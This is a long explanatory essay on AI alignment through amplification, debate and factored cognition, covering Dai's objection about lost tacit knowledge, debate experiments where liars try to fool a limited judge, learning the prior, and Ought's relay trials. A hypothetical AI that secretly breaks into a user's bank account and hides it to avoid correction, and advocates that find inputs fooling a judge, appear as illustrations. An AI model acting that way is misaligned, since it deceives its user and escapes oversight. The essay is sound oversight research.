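Psychologists have since run experiments on Polanyi's example of recognising faces. In 1987, Young, Hellawell and Hay joined the top half of one famous face to the bottom half of another and asked people to name the person in one half. People took longer when the halves lined up to form what looked like a new face than when the experimenters shifted one half sideways. Turning the pictures upside down removed the difficulty. This composite face effect suggests that we see an upright face as a whole, even when the task requires us to ignore half of it.

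An experiment by Tanaka and Farah in 1993 is closer to Dai's second premise. People learned the names of several faces and then had to choose which of two features belonged to one of them, for example which nose was Larry's. They saw either the two noses alone or two complete faces that were identical apart from the nose. Only the noses differed in either case, but people chose more accurately when they saw the complete faces. The rest of Larry's face apparently helped them use something they had learned about his nose. Seeing the whole did not help in this way with houses, scrambled faces or upside-down faces.

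This supports Dai's claim that people can have knowledge that a fragment doesn't fully bring out. But the experiment found only a difference in accuracy, so a fragment may still bring out some of that knowledge. The results for houses also suggest that the amount lost depends on the material, so we can't tell from either experiment how much a translator would lose. In the composite experiment, seeing the whole face made the task harder. An agent shown only the top half would not have had to ignore the misleading bottom half, so splitting might even help with some tasks.

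### When the lost skill is being helpful

Dai extended the translation argument to the overseer's own job. An overseer has to work out what a request means and "translate" it into smaller tasks in a way that serves the user. Its sense of how to do this may be as hard to inspect as a translator's sense of French. If agents divide this job among themselves, they may no longer be able to use that sense.

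Dai tried to describe what he does when he wants to be corrigible. He forms a picture of the user from everything he knows about that person and about people in general, and uses it to interpret the request. Then he looks for a course of action that meets the request, respects the user's values and, above all, keeps the user in control. This requires background knowledge about people, a method of building a picture of someone, and judgement about how to balance the aims when they conflict. He thought much of this was far beyond what he could put into words.

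Dai expected the resulting overseer to take requests too literally without knowing it. Recognising that a sentence is ambiguous takes a good understanding of the language, and someone who lacks it will often see one meaning and feel no doubt about it. The system could try to learn about people from outside sources, but Dai saw the same choice there between large, risky inputs and small, inadequate ones.

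In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders reached a similar view of what the restriction loses. One attraction of learning from people is that the system would approach problems as they do, so its solutions should be easier for us to understand and less likely to contain strange surprises. An overseer who may not use any implicit knowledge of whole tasks gives up much of this advantage. Dai wished Christiano had prominently warned readers to discard their old intuitions, because the agents in the early rounds would have neither human common sense nor a human grasp of language, and it was a mistake to imagine them deliberating like people.

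### Mistakes and bad intentions

Christiano replied that a system can misunderstand its user and still be corrigible. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and it secretly breaks into the user's bank because it doesn't know the user would think this wrong. Christiano called this a failure of competence. He would call the AI incorrigible if it hid the break-in because it knew the user would otherwise correct it, or if it weakened the usual ways for people to give it feedback. An AI has to do such things actively, so he thinks designers have a better chance of preventing them than of preventing every misunderstanding.

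Christiano defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its user wants, which can be read *de re* or *de dicto*. Suppose the user wants her bank left alone, and the AI, not knowing this, interferes with it. Read *de re*, the definition concerns the particular things she wants, so the AI fails it. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, in which the AI is trying to do "whatever she wants", even if it is wrong about what that is, as an equally well-meaning human assistant could be.

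Dai said that he would not naturally have understood the phrase this way. He also noted that Christiano's earlier description of corrigibility included helping users make better decisions and clarify their preferences, which seemed to require understanding people about as well as a human does. Christiano answered that he had meant an AI that helps to the best of its ability, however limited that ability is. He called Dai's argument a reasonable response to his published account of corrigibility, and a "reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work. He thought the argument did not rule out the core he hoped for, which might understand users poorly at first and improve as it is amplified.

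He did describe how agents might hold a picture of a user that none of them could grasp whole. They could send a message that in situations of kind #1 the user mostly cares about #2, but might not if the system could influence #3. Each pointer would lead to a large tree of facts, including what would change the user's mind. This explains how the group could store what it knows about someone, but not how the agents would judge a person well enough to fill in the tree.

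Distinguishing mistakes from bad intentions answers part of Dai's objection, since losing tacit knowledge does not make a cooperative agent hostile. But an assistant that is honest and eager to help may still do serious damage without that knowledge. Dai thought that an AI much worse than people at understanding its user would have to refuse most requests or make far more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano did not accept that such an AI would necessarily be more dangerous than a human assistant, since understanding the user is only one of many things that affect the risk. He also expected that by the time the system reached human level overall, its skill at predicting people would depend mainly on the trained model's capacity and how the system used it, and much less on the early rounds of amplification.

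An assistant with poor judgement can still be fairly safe if it asks before doing anything serious. Another commenter argued that knowing when to ask also takes judgement. They proposed that whenever the user would consider an action high-impact, the system must recognise it as such with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is small. They thought that meeting this standard in unfamiliar situations would require a system to extend its examples the way a person would. Christiano disagreed, because he thought simple arguments about whether an action is irreversible or uses a lot of resources would identify most of the important cases. For example, noticing that it is a serious step to sign a permanent, binding agreement doesn't take the great sophistication needed to decide whether the agreement is a good one.

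Christiano's answer works best when an action's importance shows in the resources it uses and the options it closes off. If the system can list these, small agents can check the list. They would do less well when the harm depends on what something means to a particular person. A message might humiliate someone or reveal a secret by implication, yet the list would show only an ordinary action that uses few resources. Such errors may seldom be catastrophic, and Christiano claimed that a well-meaning system would rarely make subtle but catastrophic mistakes. The other commenter expected them to be common, and neither had data on their frequency.

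Christiano also resisted treating the understanding of users as special among the skills that might be lost. He said that counting each important human ability that may not carry over to an AI as a separate risk would give thousands of risks, for abilities such as negotiating treaties, making laws and foreseeing problems five years ahead. Dai replied that an AI might do most of these things by other means, such as calculating the consequences of its options. But to calculate which consequences are good, it must already have learned what people value. Losing that understanding would therefore also impair the methods meant to make up for the other lost skills.

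The risk therefore depends largely on whether splitting tasks weakens some skills more than others. If it weakened every skill by about the same amount, the system would understand its user badly but would also be bad at hacking banks. Saunders argued similarly that bad outcomes require an overseer that is incompetent at corrigibility relative to its competence at acting in the world. He thought it somewhat likely that a system would be able to understand its own knowledge of corrigibility before it could cause harm on purpose.

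The literature on tacit knowledge suggests that the losses would be uneven. People have written down much of mathematics and programming in steps that small agents could follow, but far less about how to tell what someone means by a request. Christiano considered it implausible that an AI would be very clever in some ways and so foolish in others. Dai asked why, since meta-execution might need many more rounds to reach a given level in some fields than in others. A system that became good at programming several rounds before it became good at understanding people would be dangerous in the meantime.

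## Ways to recover a skill the overseer has lost

Christiano has proposed two ways that agents who see only small pieces might recover a lost skill. They might rebuild it from claims that are each small enough to check. They might also return to the examples from which people learn the skill, such as French sentences with English translations, and relearn it in a form that people can read.

### From a cat to a single pixel

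People recognise a cat in a photograph, as they translate a sentence, by taking in the whole, and they can't say how they do it. But Christiano thought a low-bandwidth overseer could recognise the cat. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* quotes his reason, which came from three rounds of a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving's thinking about debate.

Two debaters see a picture that the judge can't see and disagree about what it shows. They have to support each claim with simpler ones. One debater claims that the picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and that the left ear is pointy because two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate it from the background. When the debaters disagree about a single pixel, the judge may look at it.

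*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a similar game, played on a website with images of cats and dogs. The debaters can draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background, and each may reveal one pixel per game. Suppose the honest debater marks a small rectangle and claims that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar needs another explanation for the green and calls it a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits the liar to further claims about the surrounding pixels, until one of them is plainly false. One pixel each is enough because a debater who doesn't reveal a pixel to challenge a claim about its colour in effect admits that the claim is true. Irving and colleagues played informally and found it extremely difficult to lie when both sides knew how to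 play.

These glimpses are small enough for a low-bandwidth overseer. A full-colour pixel usually has one of 2²⁴ values (about 17 million), which is within the hundred million inputs that Christiano would trust. The pixel's position can stay behind a pointer.

Christiano concluded that the game provides a tree of claims, from the whole picture down to the pixels, and that amplification could classify the image by following this tree in reverse. He believed the honest debater could win quite easily, and that this "pretty strongly suggests" amplification would succeed.

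### Defending an answer and finding one

The honest debater can see the picture, so it knows at a glance that the picture shows a cat, which part to mark, and which of the liar's claims is weakest. Agents working upwards from the pixels don't have this knowledge to guide them.

Irving and colleagues use an example from mathematics to show how much work debate can save. Alice says how many primes there are below 2ⁿ and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong. Bob points to that half, Alice divides it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. With n = 40, this takes 40 halvings. Without Alice, agents who counted one number at a time would have to check about a trillion numbers. Faster methods exist, but even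 with the best one the paper cites, the number of steps roughly doubles each time n increases by two.

A debate can be short because strong players choose a single path through the tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues write that the reason for the answer is the entire tree. Amplification has to evaluate that tree without a player who already knows which branches to examine.

When agents classify a photograph in pieces, the main obstacle may be knowing when a set of edges makes an ear, rather than the number of pieces. If they keep halving a picture of a million pixels, they get about two million nested regions, and could describe each region from the descriptions of its halves. People can explain that cats have pointy ears, but few could state a rule for how they recognise a curled-up cat whose ears are hidden. A debater needs only enough claims to defeat one particular lie,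 whereas a classifier needs rules that work for every picture.

Agents could try to replace the debater's visual judgment with a search. They would try claims and counterclaims for every possible label and choose the label that survives. This works if the honest side can win whatever the liar does. Three informal rounds are weak evidence that it can, because an exhaustive search would find blind spots in the judge that a person playing a few games would miss.

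Debate avoids the difficulty by restricting only the judge. The debating agents are ordinary networks that can take in the whole image, and after training, a developer can ask one for its answer without holding a debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) cites a 2019 demonstration by Kovařík of how to train an image classifier with debate. Christiano's game is therefore better evidence for debate than for meta-execution, where no agent ever sees the whole image.

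### A judge who sees four pixels

Irving and colleagues also ran a version without people, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They first trained a small neural network, the judge, to name a digit from four or six inked pixels chosen at random. Two players then saw the whole digit, and one had to argue for the true label while the other argued for a false one. The players took turns revealing inked pixels to the judge, and the player whose label the judge scored higher won.

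| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar may change story | Honest player wins, liar must commit to a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is a demanding test, since the liar won if any of the nine false labels would have won. Committing to a label made lying much harder because the liar could no longer adapt to the pixels already revealed. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only ink, so the honest player could not point out a blank space where an 8 would have a stroke.

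The judge sees very little of the picture, but a lot by the standards of a low-bandwidth overseer. An image has 784 pixels, and an inked pixel has one of 255 shades. There are therefore at most

C(784, 4) × 255⁴ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁹

different views of four pixels, or about 66 bits. For six pixels the number is about 9 × 10²⁸, or 96 bits, compared with the 27 or so that Christiano would trust. Many of these views never occur in practice, since most digits have their ink near the middle, but even the four-pixel judge probably exceeds his limit by a wide margin. A judge who learned only the positions of three inked pixels, and not their shades, would have about 80 million possible inputs and would just fit. The experiment did not include such a judge.

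The experimenters told one player the true label, so their figures measure how well a player can defend an answer. With only ten labels, however, a program could also use the same games to find the true label, by playing each label against the other nine and choosing the one that beats them all. With six pixels, the true label beat all nine on 87.4 percent of images when its player moved first, which is the weaker position. On those images, if both sides play perfectly, no false label can also beat all its rivals when its player moves first.

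The players also could not read digits. Before each move, they simulated 10,000 continuations and used the judge's scores to choose among them. A weak judge and a large search were enough, which is encouraging for amplification.

A later experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, directly measures how often such a procedure chooses the right label. The images are digits, clothing and small colour photographs, each divided into 36 cells, of which the judge sees four. The experiment also adds a comparison missing from the original, consultancy, in which a single advocate picks whichever label and cells most convince the judge.

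In one set of trials, the judge had been trained only on random cells. As the consultant searched harder, it chose the true label less often, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points depending on the images, because it found rare views that fooled the judge. In debate, an opponent largely prevented this, so results stayed about level and ended 4.8 to 22.9 points ahead of consultancy.

But debate was only slightly better, by 2.9 points at most, than a procedure with no players, which averages the judge's opinion over every possible choice of four cells. When the researchers trained the judge on the cells the players showed it, debate no longer had a meaningful advantage over consultancy. On digits, where these judges also knew which label the advocate had chosen, consultancy picked the right label 94.4 percent of the time and the best form of debate did so 94.1 percent of the time. A network that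 saw whole digits scored 99.2 percent.

For simple images, then, many small looks can together recover much of what one small look loses, and argument adds little. This may not hold for other material. According to the experiment's write-up, random lines from a book would rarely help anyone answer a specific question about it. The researchers also let the players attach a one-bit symbol to each cell, as a minimal kind of argument, but accuracy hardly changed. The players seem to have used the symbols mostly to repeat the label, which the judge already knew. Neither experiment tests the intermediate claims about edges and ears that Christiano's game relied on.

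Both judges also learned their skill from labelled examples. Irving and colleagues trained the four-pixel judge on 50,000 batches of 128 images, each labelled with the correct digit. A person without such training could not identify a digit from four grey dots. The judges learned what small pieces mean from data, and agents who had lost their French would also need some source for that knowledge.

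Disputes about translation are harder to settle by looking at a piece. Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if what the players reveal cannot be a lie. Showing the judge a letter won't settle whether "glace" means "ice" or "chills", because the debaters disagree about how French speakers use the word. They could instead show the judge a sentence from a published book together with its translation. With enough such examples, agents could try to relearn the language.

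### Learning French again, in writing

Suppose developers have a million French sentences with their translations. A network trained on these pairs in the usual way may pick up patterns that only happened to hold in the examples, and nobody could tell by reading its weights.

In 2020, Christiano proposed searching instead for a text that helps people predict the translations. The text might contain a dictionary, grammar rules and notes on what speakers tend to leave unsaid. He called the method learning the prior because it is meant to use a person's prior, their view of what is plausible before they see the data. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version.

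Let Z be a candidate text, x a French sentence and y its translation. People judge how plausible Z is before they see the data. They also judge how likely y is as a translation of x if everything in Z is true. The search looks for the Z with the highest score:

log Prior(Z) + the sum of log P(y | x, Z) over all pairs

In an invented example, ten sentences contain "glace", which means "ice" in eight of them and "chills" in two. The scores below are in bits, and the plausibility scores are relative to the first text.

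| Candidate text | Plausibility | Fit to the ten sentences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Glace" means "ice" | 0 | −14.5 | −14.5 |
| "Glace" means "ice", but after a word for wind it can mean "chills" | −3 | −3.2 | −6.2 |
| A list of the ten sentences with their translations | −20 | 0 | −20 |

Readers of the first text give the right translation a probability of 0.9 in eight cases and 0.01 in the other two. Readers of the second text give it 0.8 in all ten. They initially consider the second text one-eighth as plausible as the first, but it fits so much better that it ends up roughly 300 times as probable. The list fits perfectly, but it makes ten separate claims that could easily have been false, and it would not help with an eleventh sentence.

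People then use the winning text to translate a random sample of the new sentences, and a model learns to predict their translations for the rest. The model still has to learn from examples, but they all come from the material it will be used on, and the step from old sentences to new ones depends on human judgement.

Barnes shows why this matters with photographs of dogs. Suppose all the huskies in the labelled photographs are standing on snow. A network may learn to label a picture "husky" when its lower half has many white pixels, and then fail on a picture of a husky on grass. A person would find it more plausible that "husky" means a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, even though both rules fit the labelled photographs equally well.

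Dai asked why, if the agents in the early rounds do little more than carry out literal instructions, we shouldn't use machine learning directly to acquire whatever they lack. Learning the prior also suggests an answer to this question. It uses machine learning to search for explanations, but people decide which explanations are plausible and what follows from them.

Much of the work suits agents who see very little, since they only have to consider one pair of sentences at a time. But for a whole language, the text Z might be a library of books, and Christiano would use amplification or debate to bring the relevant passages to people's attention. He thought the text might even run to trillions of words, in which case nobody would write it out in full and a model would produce parts of it on request. He doubted that this would work with one long, flat text. He preferred an object that leads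 to slightly simpler objects, and so on down to something a person can read. This structure is close to the tree of messages in meta-execution.

Searching for such a text is difficult because developers cannot change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a network's weights. They usually train a network by gradient descent, which works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error and then adjusts all the weights a little. Barnes and Christiano both suggest having people propose texts, or changes to a text, and training a model to imitate them. Christiano hoped developers could then search among that model's compressed internal codes, which they can adjust gradually.

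The search could also find a text that influences its readers in unintended ways. One reader of Christiano's proposal imagined a large Z full of patterns that didn't resemble human writing but helped to train the predicting model. Christiano replied that Z would remain readable, because its only purpose is to help a person make predictions. His reply addresses the risk of gibberish better than the risk of persuasive falsehoods. The search rewards a text for leading readers to the right translations, and a text could do that and also convince them of something harmful.

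### What a text can hold

Christiano named two problems with the simple version. Finding the best text might be much harder than training a network directly, and even with that text, people would predict less well than someone who had spent years practising on the examples. A person with an excellent French grammar book still translates worse than a fluent speaker, so the method may not recover the part of the skill that Dai was worried about. Christiano hoped that amplification and a much richer text would close the gap.

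Barnes has a similar worry about recognising dog breeds. Teaching someone to recognise a breed is probably much harder with words than with pictures, and people who have to check a list of features may do worse than people who recognise the dog at once. Diagrams would help, because human vision is very good. It is less clear what would help someone follow instructions about how proteins fold.

Christiano was blunter in December 2021, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. He compared Z to a reference manual and said that in general "you're completely screwed if that manual is in text". Suppose a network with a billion weights has learned to simulate how atoms move. The manual would have to contain about a billion numbers, and it would be far harder to search for than the network. A person reading one number a second would need nearly 32 years to finish it. Dividing the reading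 among many agents would not solve the problem, because they would know where the atoms were but not where the people were. Even a skill that people can describe may take up far more space in words than in a network. An image classifier might treat a certain kind of curve as evidence of a book, and a description of that curve is much longer than the few weights that recognise it.

Barnes therefore suggests that Z could be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. One note might describe a unit that detects dog ears. A blind person could then label photographs by checking which units were active, without working through edges pixel by pixel. For translation, a note might describe a unit that becomes active when "glace" is a verb. A low-bandwidth overseer could read that unit's output as a yes or no, while the reasons for it stayed inside the network.

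But the notes have to be true. A note that wrongly described the snow detector as a husky detector would still give the right answer for every labelled photograph. To catch the error, the person judging the plausibility of Z would have to notice that "husky" became active without any contribution from the ears, tail or coat. Barnes mentions some evidence that people can learn from the inside of a network. OpenAI's researchers built a collection of images showing what the parts of several vision networks respond to and, while exploring it, learned a lot about how to tell dog breeds apart. That is only an anecdote, and it concerns a task people can already do by eye.

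### Ramanujan and the street of houses

Some skills consist of having the right idea, and the group may have no examples to learn them from. In a 2019 forum post, a reader of Christiano's work asked whether HCH could "epistemically dominate" Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician famous for sudden, unexplained insights. Epistemic dominance is the form of universality in which one system takes account of everything another believes.

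In a well-known story, a friend read Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n. The numbers of the houses before house x add up to the same total as the numbers of the houses after it. If n is between 50 and 500, what are n and x? Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that produced the answers for streets of every length. He explained that he knew as soon as he heard the puzzle that the answer had to be a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, it came to mind.

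Agents with small inputs could solve the puzzle as the friend read it out. The condition is equivalent to x² = n(n + 1)/2, so they could try each n from 50 to 500 and check whether n(n + 1)/2 is a square number. They would find n = 288 and x = 204. If they also tried smaller values of n, they would find n = 8 with x = 6, and n = 49 with x = 35.

Ramanujan's answer was more general. If the agents wrote each solution as the fraction (2n + 1)/2x, they would get 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408, which come closer and closer to the square root of 2. Each fraction p/q leads to the next by a simple rule:

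(3p + 4q) / (2p + 3q)

Agents who received this rule could apply it indefinitely. Agents who had not received it might discover it by trying many ways of writing the solutions and many rules for each, but they would need some reason to try fractions of this form. Ramanujan went straight to the right form, whereas a tree of unlimited size could find it by searching. As with Dai's molecule, though, developers would still have to train a model to do every step.

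Ramanujan may also offer a result without a proof, and the group may be unable to derive or refute it. The group could decide how much to trust him by checking how often his earlier claims turned out to be true, but it would then be relying on judgement it doesn't understand. An overseer who has to catch a misleading model cannot safely do the same.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, says that amplification should produce a competitive system if a person can always break a task that is too hard for them into easier ones. He adds that only the trained people who provide the data need this ability. The system will not be competitive if the tasks that matter require flashes of insight that trees of people can't reproduce.

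### When gradient descent learns faster than people

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano worked by then, raised a more general objection in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a trained model to reveal what it knows. One plan is for people to study the world, with help from AI, until they understand it as well as the model does. The report's counterexample is that gradient descent may be more efficient than human science.

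A scientist has to think of a hypothesis before testing it. Suppose that when a certain word appears earlier in a paragraph, the chance of one translation rises from 50 to 50.5 percent. This pattern is almost useless by itself, and a researcher would need roughly 80,000 examples to establish it by the usual statistical standards. Gradient descent can adjust a network to many thousands of such patterns at once, without anyone having to think of them. People might eventually find and write down every pattern, but by then a developer who had simply trained a network would have been using it for years.

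The counterexample concerns competitiveness and leaves open whether a group with small inputs could eventually reach any level of competence. Learning the prior was partly an attempt to keep up with rival systems by using gradient descent to find the manual, so that people would not have to discover everything in it themselves. How well that works depends on whether the knowledge fits into a form that people can use.

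Christiano explained to Filan why splitting up questions can't replace this kind of learning. Nobody can work out the height of the Eiffel Tower by dividing the question into simpler ones, because someone has to look. Training by gradient descent puts many such facts into a network. People could also divide up the work of learning them by going through all the training data, but amplification requires that the trained system can do each piece of the task too, and a model that has learned the tower's height can't necessarily look it up. Similarly, a network may have learned that "glace" can mean "chills" without being able to work this out from a million sentences.

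### What became of meta-execution

Christiano conceded that meta-execution could not work alone, and he also gradually changed his views on the larger plan. In 2020 he thought that learning the prior might remove one of the largest conceptual obstacles left for amplification and debate, though he did not claim to have shown that it would work. In the 2021 interview he said that he now usually imagined approaches based on splitting tasks as including a separate search that runs alongside gradient descent. People would still divide up the work, but with help from what the search had found.

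His own research had moved on to models that understand the world through concepts people don't share. A model might reason about atoms, for example, while its users care about people and cats. He was looking for a way to translate between the two sets of concepts that would report what was actually happening rather than what a person would believe was happening. He told Filan that none of the simple versions quite worked.

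Other researchers also lost interest in meta-execution. A forum reader later asked why hardly anyone discussed it or security amplification any more, since they had found only one passing reference in three years. Another replied that such schemes seemed to build a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents, and that the bureaucracy would not necessarily behave well.

Learning the prior attracted somewhat more attention. *notes on learning the prior* sets out the idea to explain problems that Irving had raised with it, and treats it as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan. In June 2026, forum commenters were still linking to Barnes's account, including in a discussion of prompt optimisation. In prompt optimisation, developers improve a model by searching for better instructions without changing its weights, so part of what the model gains is in text that people can read.

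## Experiments in which people solve problems in short, isolated turns

In 2018 Ought began organising trials in which volunteers played the part of the short-lived agents. Ought calls the approach factored cognition, which means splitting a thinking task into small parts and giving each part to someone who doesn't know the rest.

The parts have to be self-contained. If the task is a hard physics problem, the person who receives one part should be able to finish it without having seen the problem or even knowing that it is about physics. In ordinary teams, by contrast, everyone usually knows what the team is trying to do.

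### A relay of programmers

Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a relay in which chains of players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematics and programming. One simple example asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are 190,569,291 ways, so a solver has to find a method of counting them and then write the code. The website checks the final answer, so it was clear whether a chain had succeeded.

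A player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes for one of these problems. In the relay, the first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. After ten minutes, a second player who had seen none of this took over, and so on until someone computed the right answer. On a complicated problem, a player might spend the whole ten minutes reading. The organisers therefore expected the relay to be much slower than working alone, and expected players to have to prepare small jobs for their successors.

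In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They began 40 problems, but only 25 of the chains had more than five players. They put in 48 hours of work and solved four problems.

The score of four out of forty is a poor measure of what a relay could do with enough time. The 48 hours spread over 40 problems averaged only 72 minutes each, which is less than one person might need for the harder ones. Many chains ran out of players, and fifteen of the problems received at most 50 minutes.

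One of the successes was Prize Strings, which a chain solved in three turns. In this problem, a school rewards pupils who are late at most once and never absent three days in a row. The task is to count the 30-day attendance records that earn the reward. All that matters about a record so far is whether it includes a late day and whether it ends with zero, one or two absences. That makes six cases, so one method is to keep a running total for each and update the totals each day with a short rule. Someone who sees this can write the rule in the notes, and a successor can program it without thinking about the school.

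Players came close to solving some of the unsolved problems. After 13 attempts at A Scoop of Blancmange, they had an answer that was off by about one part in a hundred million, which was not accurate enough for Project Euler. Seven people made good progress on the mathematics of Empty Chairs but did not finish it.

The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours in total on Pandigital Step Numbers. In a step number, neighbouring digits differ by one, as in 45656. The problem asks how many step numbers of up to 40 digits contain all ten digits. The players' program recorded which digits each number had used, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. That line was still there at the end, and the organisers think it probably contributed to the chain's failure. The program was too large and the problem too complicated for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes.

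A small test might have exposed the bug. The only ten-digit number of this kind is 9876543210, in which the 9 comes first and never appears again. If the rest of the program was correct, running it on ten-digit numbers would have given zero instead of one. But a player with ten minutes would have had to distrust code that dozens of people had already accepted, and then think of this test.

### What the players learned to write down

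Early in the relay, players began labeling their notes with square brackets and striking out dead ends so that later players would know what to skip. On a problem about prime numbers and geometric sequences, the notes became so messy that players spent some of their turns cleaning them up and listing what to do next.

One player later described opening a ten-page document that had no clear next step and took the full ten minutes to read. The player made the most progress when the previous player had left a specific task. For one problem about primes, the task was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do in ten minutes without understanding the full problem.

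Ought reported that three habits seemed helpful. Players could spend part of their turn preparing the next one, for instance by restating the problem more simply. They could write tests for the separate parts of the program, and they could keep a list of tasks that showed which were ready and which were still too vague. Goldhaber concluded that players should decide what a part will return before they decide how it will work, and that the software should let them hide whatever the next person doesn't need, as pointers do in meta-execution.

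These habits take practice, because a good relay player has to give up some progress on the problem to leave it in a better state. According to Ought, people usually needed several attempts to learn this, and most of the volunteers worked on only a few problems.

The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" than working alone, and they had not rigorously compared the two. Players also varied widely in skill, and some could not have solved the problems by themselves, so a chain could have failed for reasons other than splitting the work. Goldhaber later said the experiment had not been particularly informative about the larger question, since the trouble could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

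### Questions in a tree

Relay players could divide the work however they liked, and each could read everything earlier players had left. Ought's other program, Mosaic, required participants to divide the work into a tree of questions. Each participant saw only one workspace, which had a question and room to ask subquestions. Other participants answered the subquestions in their own workspaces.

The program assigned the work. It kept two people from editing the same workspace, divided effort among the main questions and made sure that people dealt with subquestions before the questions that depended on them. Ought had first planned to use a human manager, but the job was harder than expected. Each workspace also had a time budget, and a person who asked a subquestion could pass some of that time on to it, much as Christiano's agents pass on operations.

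Over two months around the end of 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions online, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, including some discussion. In six sessions, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an exam for applicants to American colleges. They had a time limit in every session except the latest, usually 90 seconds per workspace.

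A question that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took at least one or two hours in Mosaic, and more total working time than that if several people worked on it at once. The groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought believed the groups could have solved many or all of them with more time, and was confident they could learn to do so reliably. It was reluctant to draw conclusions, but said that factored cognition "seems neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also thought these sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

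The 90-second limit made people frantic, which may have made the task unnecessarily hard, so Ought became more interested in limiting text, for example to 400 characters into a workspace and 400 out. It also introduced oracles, participants with unlimited time and full background information, who directly answer the subquestions that seem easiest to divide. The other participants can then spend their hour on the interesting branches. This saves a lot of labour, but a success with oracles depends on someone having judged correctly that the skipped branches would have divided easily.

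The groups also had to agree on how to behave, for example whether someone who can't make good use of the remaining time should spend it anyway or give it back. Participants proposed norms for such cases but had not yet settled on a set that everyone followed.

Ought published the trees of questions from these sessions, along with participants' feedback and a growing collection of strategies. It described the sessions as exploratory, meant to help it run better ones. Later sessions were supposed to divide the work much more finely, closer to what a developer would need as training data. Ought's list of publications from the project includes the Mosaic software but no full report on answering questions with it. Its later technical report, from January 2020, is about judging arguments one step at a time.

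### What splitting does when someone else has planned it

Crowdsourcing companies had been dividing work among strangers for years. On services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, people do short tasks for small payments, and the customer normally decides in advance how to divide the job. The workers therefore don't have to divide it themselves, which is the part of factored cognition that gave relay players so much trouble. A fixed division also lets researchers compare results on the same task when it is done whole and in pieces, a comparison that neither of Ought's trials made.

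Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015), in *Break It Down*, made this comparison with 110 paid participants and three kinds of task.

| Task | Participants | Whole version | Version in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 42 | Add up ten prices on a receipt | Add one price at a time to a running total |
| Sorting | 28 | Put seven lines of ten numbers in order of how many are odd | Say which of two lines has more odd numbers |
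| Transcription | 40 | Type out about 30 seconds of an audiobook | Type out five shorter clips |

Each participant did one kind of task both whole and in pieces, with and without interruptions, in random order. Overall, tasks took longer in pieces. Without interruptions, the arithmetic task took about 55 seconds whole. Cheng and colleagues report that it took about 42 seconds longer in pieces, though the estimate from their statistical model is 19 seconds. Transcription was not significantly slower in pieces, perhaps because people pause a recording anyway.

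People also made fewer errors in all three kinds of task when the work was split into pieces. In the statistical model, the share of wrong receipt totals falls from about 10 to 5 percent. On average, 77 percent of participants found the pieces easier. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the extra steps helped because people had to write down what they would otherwise have kept in their heads.

Splitting a task can improve accuracy when someone has supplied a good method. But each participant in this experiment did all the pieces of the task, so nobody had to rely on a stranger's running total or work without knowing what the total was for. The experiment therefore measures the effect of splitting a task, but not the effect of isolating the people who do it. Cheng and colleagues also note that many complex tasks have no obvious structure to split along.

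In a system called Turkomatic, the crowd did the planning as well. According to 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a set of study notes on the system, unsupervised workers had difficulty planning. They succeeded at an interesting range of tasks when the designers recruited more knowledgeable workers and let the customer review and edit the work in progress. The notes also record that, without the customer's help, workers had to plan with only a limited understanding of what the customer wanted. Dai had raised much the same worry about an overseer who divides up the interpretation of a request.

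Writing is harder to divide than adding up a receipt, because each paragraph has to fit the ones around it. *Supporting Collaborative Writing with Microtasks* (Teevan, Iqbal and von Veh, 2016) describes a program that divides report writing into three kinds of small task: suggesting ideas, labelling them, and writing a paragraph from a few related ideas. Each person can work knowing little about what the others are doing. The groups quickly produced a wide variety of ideas but still needed to coordinate on work such as discussion and brainstorming.

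*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) is the sharpest criticism of fixed divisions. It studied 22 workers in six online teams, each with a web development project and a workflow that divided it into tasks in advance. The workflows helped people coordinate. According to 1Cademy's *Workflows Encode the Best Practices*, teams organised by role instead had inconsistent plans, which led people to work in a poor order and miss essential steps. But the workflows often kept workers from changing the plan when the project turned out differently than expected. Retelny and colleagues argue that complex work needs such changes, so it may remain out of reach for any workflow fixed in advance. Their evidence comes from case studies, with no controlled comparison like Cheng's.

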